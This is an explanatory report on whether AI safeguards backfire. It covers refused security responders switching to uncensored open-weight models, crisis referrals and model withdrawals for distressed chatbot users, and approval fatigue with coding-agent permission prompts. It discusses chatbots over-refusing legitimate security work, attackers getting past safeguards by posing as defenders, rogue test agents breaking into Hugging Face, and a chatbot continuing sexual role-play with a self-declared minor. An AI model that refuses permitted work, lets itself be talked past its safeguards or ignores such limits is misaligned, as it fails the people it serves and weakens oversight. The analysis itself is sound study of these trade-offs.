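The best-documented case of switching comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI security test broke into its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), responders trying to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events first sent the material to leading AI models through commercial services. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked the requests.

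The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own computers. They used it to finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running it locally also kept the attacker's data, and the stolen credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and shared its experience with the providers. It advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own infrastructure before an attack. In an X post quoted by teiss' *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, the company's co-founder Clément Delangue went further and called for all defenders to have more powerful models without restrictions.

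In this case a refusal clearly sent users to another tool, but the switch helped them. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* argues that changing models delayed the response, though Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't mention a delay. Any harm from a delay came from the refusal, and switching to GLM-5.2 limited it.

The letter *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a team of defenders who met the same obstacle when Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused their security requests. These accounts show that some users switch tools after a refusal, but they can't show how common this is, because people who switch successfully are more likely to write about it than people who give up.

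There is even less evidence about malicious users. Cisco Talos says state-sponsored hackers switched to running models on their own computers after AI companies banned them. A ban gives a user a stronger reason to switch than a single refusal does, so refusals may have a different effect. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research an attack. The report doesn't establish that a refusal elsewhere led this person to the uncensored model.

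The closest thing to usage data comes from the same voting site that Pasch studied, since renamed LMArena. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, built a statistical model of which requests people choose to make and which replies they prefer. Closed models gave better answers and had a larger market share overall, but they refused more, which let weaker open models compete for risky requests. Kireyev and Vitorino estimate that a rule requiring every model to refuse the same things could shift users back towards the closed models.

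This supports the idea that refusals make open models more attractive. But voters on the site saw both replies side by side, so choosing the more permissive model took one click. Ordinarily, a refused user has to find another tool, and perhaps install and pay for it. No public survey appears to have measured how many security researchers or other users do this after a refusal.

### How easy it is to find an uncensored model

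People can switch to an uncensored model only if they can find and run one, and this has become much easier. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted altered models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. It also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a software-sharing site, that used or recommended such models.

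The researchers classified a quarter of these applications as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The rest could be used for either legitimate or harmful purposes. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%, followed by security tools and document-processing software at 16% each.

The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The timing points to easier installation as the cause, rather than stricter refusals by commercial chatbots. Growth sped up in mid-2025, as a service that lets people install models with a single command matured. An automated tool for altering models later raised the output of new uncensored models from about 89 a month to about 338, but it only appeared in November 2025, when applications were already growing quickly. Their growth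 therefore followed ease of use more closely than the supply of models.

Refusals played some part, because nobody would alter a model to stop it refusing if it never refused. But 10a Labs counted files and software, not the people who made them, and its data can't show whether those people had first been refused by a commercial chatbot. Some may have wanted privacy, lower costs or sexual fiction from the start. The counts are also rough, since a language model sorted the search results and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgments.

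Existing copies would limit any attempt to reverse the trend. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 models, but further copies of them remain in circulation, according to 10a Labs. If refusals helped create this supply, reducing them now would not remove it.

### Are the alternatives less safe?

Uncensored models are more likely to answer harmful requests. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 repositories of altered models and tested some of them. 10a Labs reports that the tested models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. The 16 mainstream models that Li and colleagues tested fully or partly complied with 21% of harmful requests. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the studies used different requests.

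How much harm results when users switch to another model depends partly on how capable that model is, and open-weight models have been catching up. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* put them less than a year behind the leading closed models. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put the best of them about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI had estimated in October a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

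Price is no longer much of a barrier either. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at roughly half the running cost. Security expert Bruce Schneier's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* argues that closed models' lead of a few months is too short for restrictions on them to keep attackers from getting similar abilities. But those months can still matter if defenders use them to find and fix weaknesses.

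However, most people can't run the best open-weight models at home. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that large models need expensive hardware, and that those that fit on ordinary machines are typically much weaker. About 41% of the altered models in the 10a Labs data have only 3 to 8 billion parameters. Someone who moves from a leading chatbot to a laptop model may therefore lose far more than three months of progress. Paid services that host uncensored models can narrow this gap for people who lack the hardware.

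Whether a weaker model is safer depends on the request. Someone who wants help hacking a company will probably do less damage with a model that is bad at programming. But a person asking which drugs are dangerous together needs correct information, and a small model that always answers is more likely to get it wrong. The claim that refusals push people towards danger is therefore more plausible for requests about users' own safety than for requests that need advanced technical skill. The best-documented case of switching, at Hugging Face, involved neither kind of request.

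### When would total harm rise?

The break-even share of users who go elsewhere is *h*/*k*, the harm from an answer divided by the harm from the other tool. This formula can mislead when users have opposite aims. For a defender, a useful answer prevents harm, so *h* is negative. Refusing a defender therefore increases harm even if nobody goes elsewhere, and a defender who finds another tool reduces it.

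Suppose a provider receives 1,000 requests to analyse attack code. Defenders send 900, and answering them would prevent 9 break-ins. Attackers send the other 100, and answering them would enable 20. An open-weight model would be equally useful to both groups. The table counts the break-ins that answers enable and those that defenders fail to prevent.

| Policy | Who switches after a refusal | Enabled | Not prevented | Total |
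|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | Nobody | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Refuse everyone | 30% of attackers, no defenders | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Refuse everyone | 60% of attackers, no defenders | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| Refuse everyone | 60% of attackers, a third of defenders | 12 | 6 | 18 |

Refusing everyone is better than answering everyone if few attackers switch to less safe tools, and slightly worse if most attackers switch and defenders don't. If some defenders switch too, refusing is better again. A survey showing that many refused users move to open models would therefore not settle whether refusals cause harm, because that also depends on what those users were trying to do.

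The argument for refusals is that they make some attackers give up, settle for a weaker tool or lose time. These effects are as hard to observe as displacement, because an attack that never happens leaves no trace. Easy access would probably help some attackers. According to teiss, attackers in recent breaches persuaded AI models that they were doing legitimate defensive work, and this has made companies wary of loosening their safeguards.

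### Safer partial answers

With safe-completions, OpenAI tries to make its models refuse less often without giving dangerous help. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, illustrate how brittle hard refusals can be with two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material. OpenAI's older o3 model answered the request that resembled an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one.

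Under the new method, training first shows the model three ways to respond. It can answer fully, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline and suggest an alternative. Reinforcement learning then scores each answer by the formula

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the safety score is lower for more severe violations. An answer can count as helpful if it does the task or offers a useful and safe substitute.

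Multiplying the scores for helpfulness and safety prevents a very helpful answer from making up for a complete failure of safety. Suppose, with invented scores, that a full answer to a dangerous question gets 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal gets 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, while a general explanation of the risks gets 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Training then favours the general explanation. If the scores were added instead, the full answer would get 1 and the bare refusal 1.1, so dangerous help would be rewarded almost as much as refusing.

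Yuan and colleagues isolated the effect of this training by comparing two models that differed only in whether they had learned to refuse or to give safe-completions. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and scored four answers to each. Safe-completions improved safety on ambiguous requests and kept it about the same on clearly harmless or malicious ones. Among safe answers to malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale because the model offered warnings and alternatives instead of just refusing.

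The researchers also compared o3 with the reasoning version of GPT-5, which had the new training. GPT-5 was safer by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 points on malicious ones, though it differed from o3 in many other ways. On 620 prompts about biological risks, both models sometimes gave unsafe answers. Graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

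Human reviewers largely agreed with the automated scores. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal model in 30%. Safety dropped slightly in only one category, malicious requests about illegal activity, and the researchers think the extra failures there were mostly minor.

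The method should reduce displacement, since it replaces many outright refusals with the general answers that people in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues disliked least. But OpenAI tested it on a fixed set of prompts and did not follow users afterwards. A person who wants the missing details still has a reason to look for them elsewhere. The general answer could even teach a determined person enough to use another tool more effectively, and scoring single answers can't detect that.

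General advice on security practice would also have been little use to Hugging Face, whose responders needed a model to read thousands of real attack commands. *CyberDualEval* shows that OpenAI's later models still refuse much of what security professionals ask for.

### Verified access for security professionals

Another remedy is to verify who is asking. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program let security professionals apply for looser limits. According to WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, approved users can get more help with work such as analysing malware, assessing weaknesses and checking repairs. Even for approved users, both companies still block requests for ransomware, mass data theft and tools for controlling hacked computers.

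Verifying an account gives the provider information that a request can't, however it is worded. Attackers can claim to be defenders, and in the competition data a claim of authorisation did little to help real defenders. In the invented example, if every defender had verified access and no attacker did, refusing the attackers would leave 12 break-ins even if 60% of the attackers switched tools. That is fewer than under any policy in the table.

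Real vetting will be less accurate, and an attacker who steals a verified account gets the looser limits too. Honest users have to identify themselves and wait, and the company decides who qualifies. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* warns that such gatekeepers could restrict access unfairly. Independent researchers and small organisations may find it harder than large security firms to prove that their work is legitimate.

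Approval may also come too late. WWT reports that some applicants get it within a business day, but the intruders at Hugging Face spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. WWT therefore advises companies to verify at least one account before an incident. Even with a verified account, investigators would have to send stolen credentials and attack data to an outside provider.

Hugging Face avoided both the wait and the data transfer by running its own model. Cisco Talos notes that most organisations lack the expertise to do this at short notice. A refusal during an attack may leave them with no other tool ready, rather than drive them to a less safe one.

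## Do crisis scripts, routing and model withdrawal push distressed users away?

A refusal can make a person in distress feel rejected by something they had come to trust, whereas it may only delay a security team. The suspected loop begins when people confide in a warm chatbot that is available at any hour and become attached to it. The provider then adds safeguards, such as crisis referrals, reminders that the chatbot isn't human, a switch to a more cautious model, age limits or the withdrawal of a model. Some users feel abandoned, and they hide their distress or move to a product with fewer protections. If they come to harm there, that harm becomes a reason for more safeguards.

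*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment that varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its users. Relationship-seeking models increased every measure of attachment, including how much people relied on the AI and how comfortable they felt sharing personal information. Sharing that information may then deepen the attachment, since *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), which followed users over time, found that confiding in AI companions can make people more dependent on them.

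Evidence on the later links in the chain comes mostly from interviews, surveys and public posts. A provider's logs don't record what people have stopped telling it or what happens to them after they leave.

### Why providers added these safeguards

Lawsuits allege that chatbots on Character.AI, a platform where people talk to user-created characters, contributed to teenagers' suicides. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* notes that recent deaths have also been linked to ChatGPT. A lawsuit doesn't establish what caused a death, but many people are at risk. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That would be 750,000 people a week, based on the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025.

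People at higher risk are more likely to report harmful behaviour from chatbots. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 US adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. About 54% said a chatbot had encouraged something harmful, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an ungrounded belief. The share was 44% among people without active suicidal thoughts in the past year and 67% among those with them. Of the 21 people who had spent time in a psychiatric hospital, 19 reported at least one of these behaviours. How often people used AI for support didn't explain the difference. People in worse distress may have steered conversations towards riskier subjects, or remembered bad replies more clearly.

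Earlier models could miss obvious danger. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran a scripted conversation in which a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm described acute distress. GPT-4o averaged 3.6 out of 10 for crisis detection on its second and third replies, while the newer GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

Attachment can also make users poor judges of a safeguard. *Technological folie à deux* argues that an emotional relationship with a chatbot may be the biggest obstacle to assessing its answers dispassionately. Users may therefore object to an interruption that could have helped them.

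California put some of these safeguards into law in October 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Regulations Approved by California Gov. Newsom* (2025) reported. Since January 2026, the state has required companion chatbots, those capable of an ongoing relationship with a user, to refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Operators must publish their procedures, and people injured by a violation can sue. From July 2027, operators must also file yearly reports that include the number of crisis referrals, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. That number won't measure how many people accepted the help they were offered.

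### What chatbots do when a user declines help

Many people do decline. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested 17 chatbots from eight companies on what happens next. They ran 2,550 scripted conversations in September 2026, each in three stages:

1. A simulated user disclosed a wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide, or an intention to act on them. Clinicians had written five opening messages for each level.
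2. When the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, for example by saying they would rather keep talking to the chatbot. The user repeated this up to ten times, stopping as soon as a reply no longer contained a referral.
3. The user changed the subject and sent ten lines about medieval history.

The chatbots recommended outside help in their first reply in 99.7% of conversations, and nearly always named a specific resource such as a crisis line. They differed in how long they kept recommending help after the user declined. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first refusal, sustaining its referrals through an average of 0.01 refusals, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 of the 10. Eight of the chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations.

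How often a chatbot repeated its referral was a poor guide to the quality of its response. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its referral, but after the change of subject it asked whether the user was safe in only 0.7% of its replies. The four Claude models rarely repeated a referral, but they asked about safety in nearly every reply after the user declined. Only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged people to seek help asked what was stopping them.

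When the user had expressed an intention to act, the chatbots refused 1.26 more times on average than after a passive wish to be dead. The odds that they would bring up outside help again after the change of subject were also about ten times as high.

Nepal and colleagues could compare five chatbots with their predecessors, and in all five the newer version gave up sooner. Persistence fell most in two OpenAI models, by about half. The researchers couldn't determine why. Developers may have trained the models to be less repetitive because users disliked the repetition. If so, the models' persistence would have prompted the design changes that reduced it, but nobody outside the companies has the evidence to check this.

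Chatbots that stopped making referrals sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. This could contribute to the first link of the loop, because a person who turns down a crisis line gets a chatbot that promises to stay. It could also keep someone talking through a dangerous night. The simulated user followed the same script whatever the chatbot wrote, so the audit can't show which effect is stronger. The researchers also tested the models without the extra instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add.

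### Do crisis referrals lead people to help?

In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 89% of people had received a suggestion from a chatbot to seek professional or crisis support, and most of them thought chatbots should do this. But people who received one were no more likely to report contacting a professional afterwards (odds ratio 1.09, where 1 means no association; 95% interval 0.66 to 1.86). The interval is wide enough to include a useful benefit or a moderate deterrent effect.

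Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer looked more promising and were associated with twice the odds of contacting a trusted person. One explanation is that most participants already had professional care, with 71% in therapy or on psychiatric medication. The most common reason for turning to AI instead of a person, given by 62%, was not wanting to burden or worry someone, a concern that a crisis number doesn't address. About 31% said they couldn't afford professional help.

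It may also revive the fear that led someone to the chatbot. About a fifth of participants said they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One worried that going into hospital would leave nobody to care for their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease.

The survey can't establish whether referrals work. People in deeper crisis probably get more referrals and may also be less willing to seek help, which could hide a real benefit. Participants also had to remember conversations from the past year, and the researchers didn't check which services participants contacted.

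People at higher risk had a weaker preference for being given crisis resources or handed over to a person. Participants ranked six replies to a user who said they were thinking about killing themselves. Three replies kept the conversation going, and three offered crisis resources or a connection to a person. The researchers subtracted the average rank of the second three replies from that of the first three, giving a score from −3 to +3, where a positive number favours resources or a handover. The average score was +1.30 for people without suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 for those with such thoughts, and +0.07 for those with two or more signs of high risk.

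Clinicians have long observed that people with more severe symptoms tend to be less willing to seek help, which they call help negation, so it would be a mistake to blame that pattern on chatbots. Nepal and colleagues also point out that only a minority of people call a crisis line when a search engine shows them one. The highest-risk group in the survey was close to indifferent to referrals on average, rather than rejecting them outright. The most popular reply overall acknowledged what the user had said and then gave standard crisis resources.

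Even a referral that the user doesn't follow may do some good. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who used AI during a mental health crisis, describes one who was frustrated that the chatbot mostly kept telling them to call a helpline. They went to sleep without calling. Across the study, 16% of respondents said they had simply gone to sleep after talking to an AI. The researchers consider this less desirable than getting help, but also a sign that the immediate danger had eased.

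### When a referral feels like rejection

For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. The researchers counted both outright refusals and replies that redirected the user as refusals. Some users described feeling ashamed, angry or betrayed. One said being told to see a doctor was infantilising, since anyone with a computer and a telephone already knew that option existed. Another worried that calling 988, the US crisis line, could bring police to the door.

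In two of the interviews, similar experiences ended differently. One user was angry and sad when ChatGPT stopped discussing a subject, and compared it to losing a friend. They later thought ChatGPT had been right to recommend help and wished they had listened sooner. However, this user lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. Another user used ChatGPT for spiritual guidance as well as mental health support. After it repeatedly deflected questions about prayer and ritual, they switched to Gemini, and found that it gave some guidance but couldn't go as deep.

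One user reported switching to Gemini, which is stronger evidence than a threat to leave. But Gemini is another mainstream chatbot with safeguards, so nothing suggests that this user moved to a more dangerous one. The evidence that people hide their distress is even weaker. One user felt less safe and wondered what the company would do with the conversation, and a clinician described clients who threatened to stop confiding in her after she had to report a suicide risk. The study did not compare what people disclosed before and after a chatbot redirected them.

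The professionals generally supported referrals, though they knew how a referral could feel to the user. One compared a bare crisis number to the AI hanging up on the user. Another said any reply might be misread, but referring the person to a human was still the safest default. A third pointed out that a human professional can observe the person and judge their mood, which a chatbot can't. In the survey, professionals rated refusals 4.07 on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, and users rated them 3.64. Both averages are close to neutral, even though most of the examples came from online complaints and news stories.

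A referral can upset more people than it helps and still reduce harm overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people see a referral. Twenty of them get human help they wouldn't otherwise have sought, and 50 others leave in frustration. If the help lowers each person's chance of a suicide attempt by five percentage points, it prevents one attempt on average. If leaving raises each person's chance by one point, it adds half an attempt, so the referral still prevents half an attempt overall. At those rates, it would do net harm only if more than 100 people left. But if the people who leave are in much greater danger, and leaving raises their chance by four points, it would do net harm if more than 25 left.

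A chatbot's earlier relationship with a user may matter as much as how it words a referral. Tang and colleagues argue that users experienced refusals as a break in a relationship that other features of the product had encouraged. They suggest that a refusal after months of intimacy has a different effect on safety from the same refusal by a chatbot that explained its limits early and kept some distance. If they are right, the provider could keep the referral and reduce the harm it causes by making the product less intimate.

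### Reminders that a chatbot isn't human

In a February 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University argued that reminding users a chatbot isn't human may strengthen the attachment the reminders are meant to weaken. People in relationships with chatbots usually know they are talking to a machine and become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or spread gossip. A reminder could therefore encourage them to reveal more, which tends to strengthen the bond.

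Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also warn that reminding already isolated people that their one source of support isn't a person may hurt them. In the most extreme case, they fear someone might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot. UW-Milwaukee reports that a young person who died by suicide expressed such a wish in their final message.

Each step of this argument is plausible, and some steps have evidence behind them, but the paper doesn't report a trial of reminders. A final message can show what someone was thinking without showing that a reminder prompted the thought. The two researchers accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts and less harmful in less emotional conversations, and call for research on wording and timing.

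California's final rule is narrower than the one its legislature first considered. A California Assembly analysis describes a draft that would have required a reminder for every user at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours afterwards. The enacted law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, requires the three-hourly message by default only for users the operator knows are minors. That message must also suggest a break, which could help even if the reminder about the chatbot's nature does nothing. A trial could separate the two effects by giving some users only the break suggestion.

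### What users said when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company brought the old model back as an option. In September it began routing some conversations to a different model from the one the user had selected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models mid-chat when the subject was sensitive or emotional. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

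The withdrawal of GPT-4o was only partly a safeguard, since companies routinely replace old models. But GPT-4o had become markedly more flattering in April 2025, and OpenAI had presented a reduction in users' emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over it.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some people wrote that they were grieving, or that the model had saved them from anxiety and depression.

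People were also angry about losing their choice of model. Among posts with strongly coercive language, such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also included demands about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. The first group had only 31 posts, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the gap suggests that some of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change, and that more notice or a longer overlap between models might have reduced it.

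Some users objected to routing itself. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026, of which 57,419 had enough content to classify. About 8% were mainly about routing, safety mechanisms and other interventions in how the model behaved. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 21% called for an end to such interventions or a remedy for their effects.

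Very few people wrote about going elsewhere. Only 2.3% of the posts were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o, though 28% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model said nothing else was equivalent. Lai also found few accounts of moving to another service, and suggests that many users saw their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o. One user wrote that a companion called Rui was no longer himself without GPT-4o. Someone who believes this can't take their companion to another company, so they can only demand the model's return.

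The 2.3% figure doesn't measure how many people left, because someone who has settled into another chatbot has little reason to keep posting under #keep4o. The 6,270 accounts in the collection also wrote about ten posts each, so the most committed campaigners are counted many times. A language model assigned the posts' subjects, and Wu has so far published reliability checks only for the reasons people gave. People do sometimes move to another chatbot. Lai cites a 2024 study by Jaime Banks of the closure of the companion app Soulmate, in which some users tried to recreate their companion on another service.

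The posts are good evidence that the withdrawal upset people, but they can't show that anyone's mental health got worse. People write public posts for an audience, and a campaign gives them a reason to describe their loss in the strongest terms. Others may have suffered without posting. To find out whether users' mental health got worse, researchers would have needed to assess the same people before and after the withdrawal, and ideally compare them with people who kept access. No published study appears to have done this.

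### Were the newer models colder?

Many #keep4o users complained that GPT-4o's successors lacked its empathy. Keeman and Keeman tested this claim with 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, loneliness, panic attacks and romantic attachment to an AI. They ran each conversation five times with each of three OpenAI models, producing 2,100 replies. An automated judge then scored the replies against criteria drawn from clinical psychology. The table shows average scores out of 10.

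| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Safety of advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The small differences in empathy could be due to chance. The newer models detected crises better but were more likely to give advice that, under the criteria, only professionals should give. In the conversation about panic attacks, the advice score fell from 9.68 with GPT-4o to 7.64 with GPT-5-mini.

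These scores don't match the users' main complaint, but they don't refute it. The test used GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than the GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o for many protesters. It connected to the models directly, without ChatGPT's memory, its routing or months of shared history, which were a large part of what people said they had lost. A reply can score well for empathy and still feel unfamiliar to the user. The automated judge may also miss differences that people notice, and no human experts checked its scores. Michael Keeman founded the company that makes the scoring tool.

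Keeman and Keeman suggest that users remembered GPT-4o's best moments. Its crisis detection varied about twice as much as GPT-5-mini's, so they think it may have produced more unusually moving replies and more dangerous failures. But its empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's and less than those of o4-mini, which inspired no comparable movement. They point out that few ordinary users talked to o4-mini. Their explanation for GPT-4o remains a guess because the study didn't ask users which conversations they remembered.

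### Closing open-ended chat to minors

After the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, Character.AI went further than reminders or referrals and closed open-ended conversations to users under 18 from 25 November 2025. The platform had been very popular with young people, and some teenagers reportedly used it for up to seven hours a day.

Age restrictions on companion chatbots cut some young users off from something they valued. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on these chatbots, quotes one user who wrote that an app had helped them manage their mental health until an age limit shut them out. Another argued that many teenagers mainly used such apps for comfort and creativity, and that the restrictions treated everyone as if they had come for sexual content. A third called for sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual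 material rather than a complete ban.

The same study shows why a company might not trust a narrower limit to work. One user reported that a chatbot continued with sexual language and unwanted physical contact in a role-play story after they told it they were underage. A working age limit would keep a child out of such a conversation even if the content filter failed.

The age limit depends on knowing who is a child. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, describes the platform's age checks as weak because users can sign up with a false age, and mentions anecdotal reports that young people still get in. The limit could backfire if a teenager claims to be an adult and gets the adult version of the product. That teenager may also lose protections an honest one would have, because California's rule on breaks and reminders applies only to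 users the operator knows are minors.

The closure's overall effect on young people's safety depends on how many lied about their age, how many moved to other companion apps, and how many stopped using companion apps. Some adults responded to the age-check laws for pornography by using VPNs or moving to sites that ignored the law. Teenagers looking for comfort may behave differently, and those laws didn't take away a companion. No study appears to have followed Character.AI's young users through the closure, so its effect is much less well documented than the deaths that prompted it or the complaints that followed.

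## Do approval prompts and other protections make people less careful?

A safeguard can also make people who keep using the product less careful, in two ways. In habituation, people see so many requests for approval that they learn to approve without reading. In risk compensation, people who feel protected take risks they would otherwise avoid. The two problems need different remedies. Fewer and better-chosen prompts could help someone who has stopped reading them, but not someone who gives an AI riskier work because it has a safety filter.

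### Alerts that people stop reading

Hospitals saw people become habituated to warnings long before AI agents existed. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, interacting drugs and unusual doses. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many overrides were reasonable, because doctors often have good reasons for prescriptions that the software flags. But the number of alerts also seems to matter. Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported in 2017 that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder they received during a patient's visit.

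In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automating an industrial process leaves a person to supervise it and take over when it fails. But even a motivated person can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour, and people who seldom do the work lose the skills they need in an emergency.

### How Claude Code users respond to permission prompts

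A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs software on a person's behalf. When Anthropic launched its agent, Claude Code, it could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks. Users approved about 93% of prompts, and the company concedes that a feature designed for oversight could arguably have had the opposite effect. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the approval rate at 97%.

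A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user will have a 97% approval rate. To measure attention, researchers have to plant a command that people should reject.

Anthropic studied 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

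Habituation would produce this decline, but so would tiredness, and Anthropic doesn't report randomly assigning people to see more or fewer prompts. Testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on, so repetition within the session explains only a small part of their failure to stop them. They may have already had the habit of approving prompts from using other software, or cared less because the code wasn't their own.

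People are better at spotting danger when they are looking for it. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. Over about 40,000 plays, they missed about a third of the threats. The players chose to take part and knew that some commands would be malicious, so their results aren't directly comparable with those of Anthropic's testers, but they suggest that many of the testers could have recognised the danger if they had been looking for it.

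### When more prompts catch fewer dangers

The share of dangerous commands that a user stops is *cq*, where *c* is the share that trigger a prompt and *q* is the share of those that the user rejects. Adding prompts raises *c* but can lower *q*.

This example assumes that the number of prompts caused the whole decline in Anthropic's experiment. If an agent asked about everything, *c* would be 100% and, late in a session, *q* would be 5%, so users would stop 5% of dangerous commands. An agent that asked rarely enough to keep *q* at 17% would do equally well if its prompts covered only 5/17, or about 30%, of those commands. If its prompts covered 60%, users would stop about 10%, twice as many.

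Removing the wrong prompts could still make things worse. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated users who became more likely to approve with each prompt they saw. When the agent asked only about payment amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.31 per session, including 0.25 per session from actions that no longer needed approval. The researchers assumed how quickly users tired of prompts, and changing that rate changed which policy worked best.

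A prompt may also tell the user too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents misusing files. In 31 of them, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the user's files. It might name a script without showing its code. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval for every action, which spared them hundreds of prompts per session.

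People who turn off all approval prompts are the strongest argument that the prompts help create the harm they are meant to prevent. Prompts that stop only one dangerous command in seven still give some protection, and these people lose it. In Anthropic's data, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. About half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Some people would bypass checks under any design, but the extra prompts make someone less safe if they would have tolerated five and turned them all off because there were fifty.

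### Sandboxes and automatic approval

Anthropic's first remedy was a sandbox, which limits the agent to certain folders and network connections and lets it work within them without asking. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) gives approval fatigue as one reason for the change. The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. Its limits hold even when the user isn't paying attention, but some tasks need access outside them.

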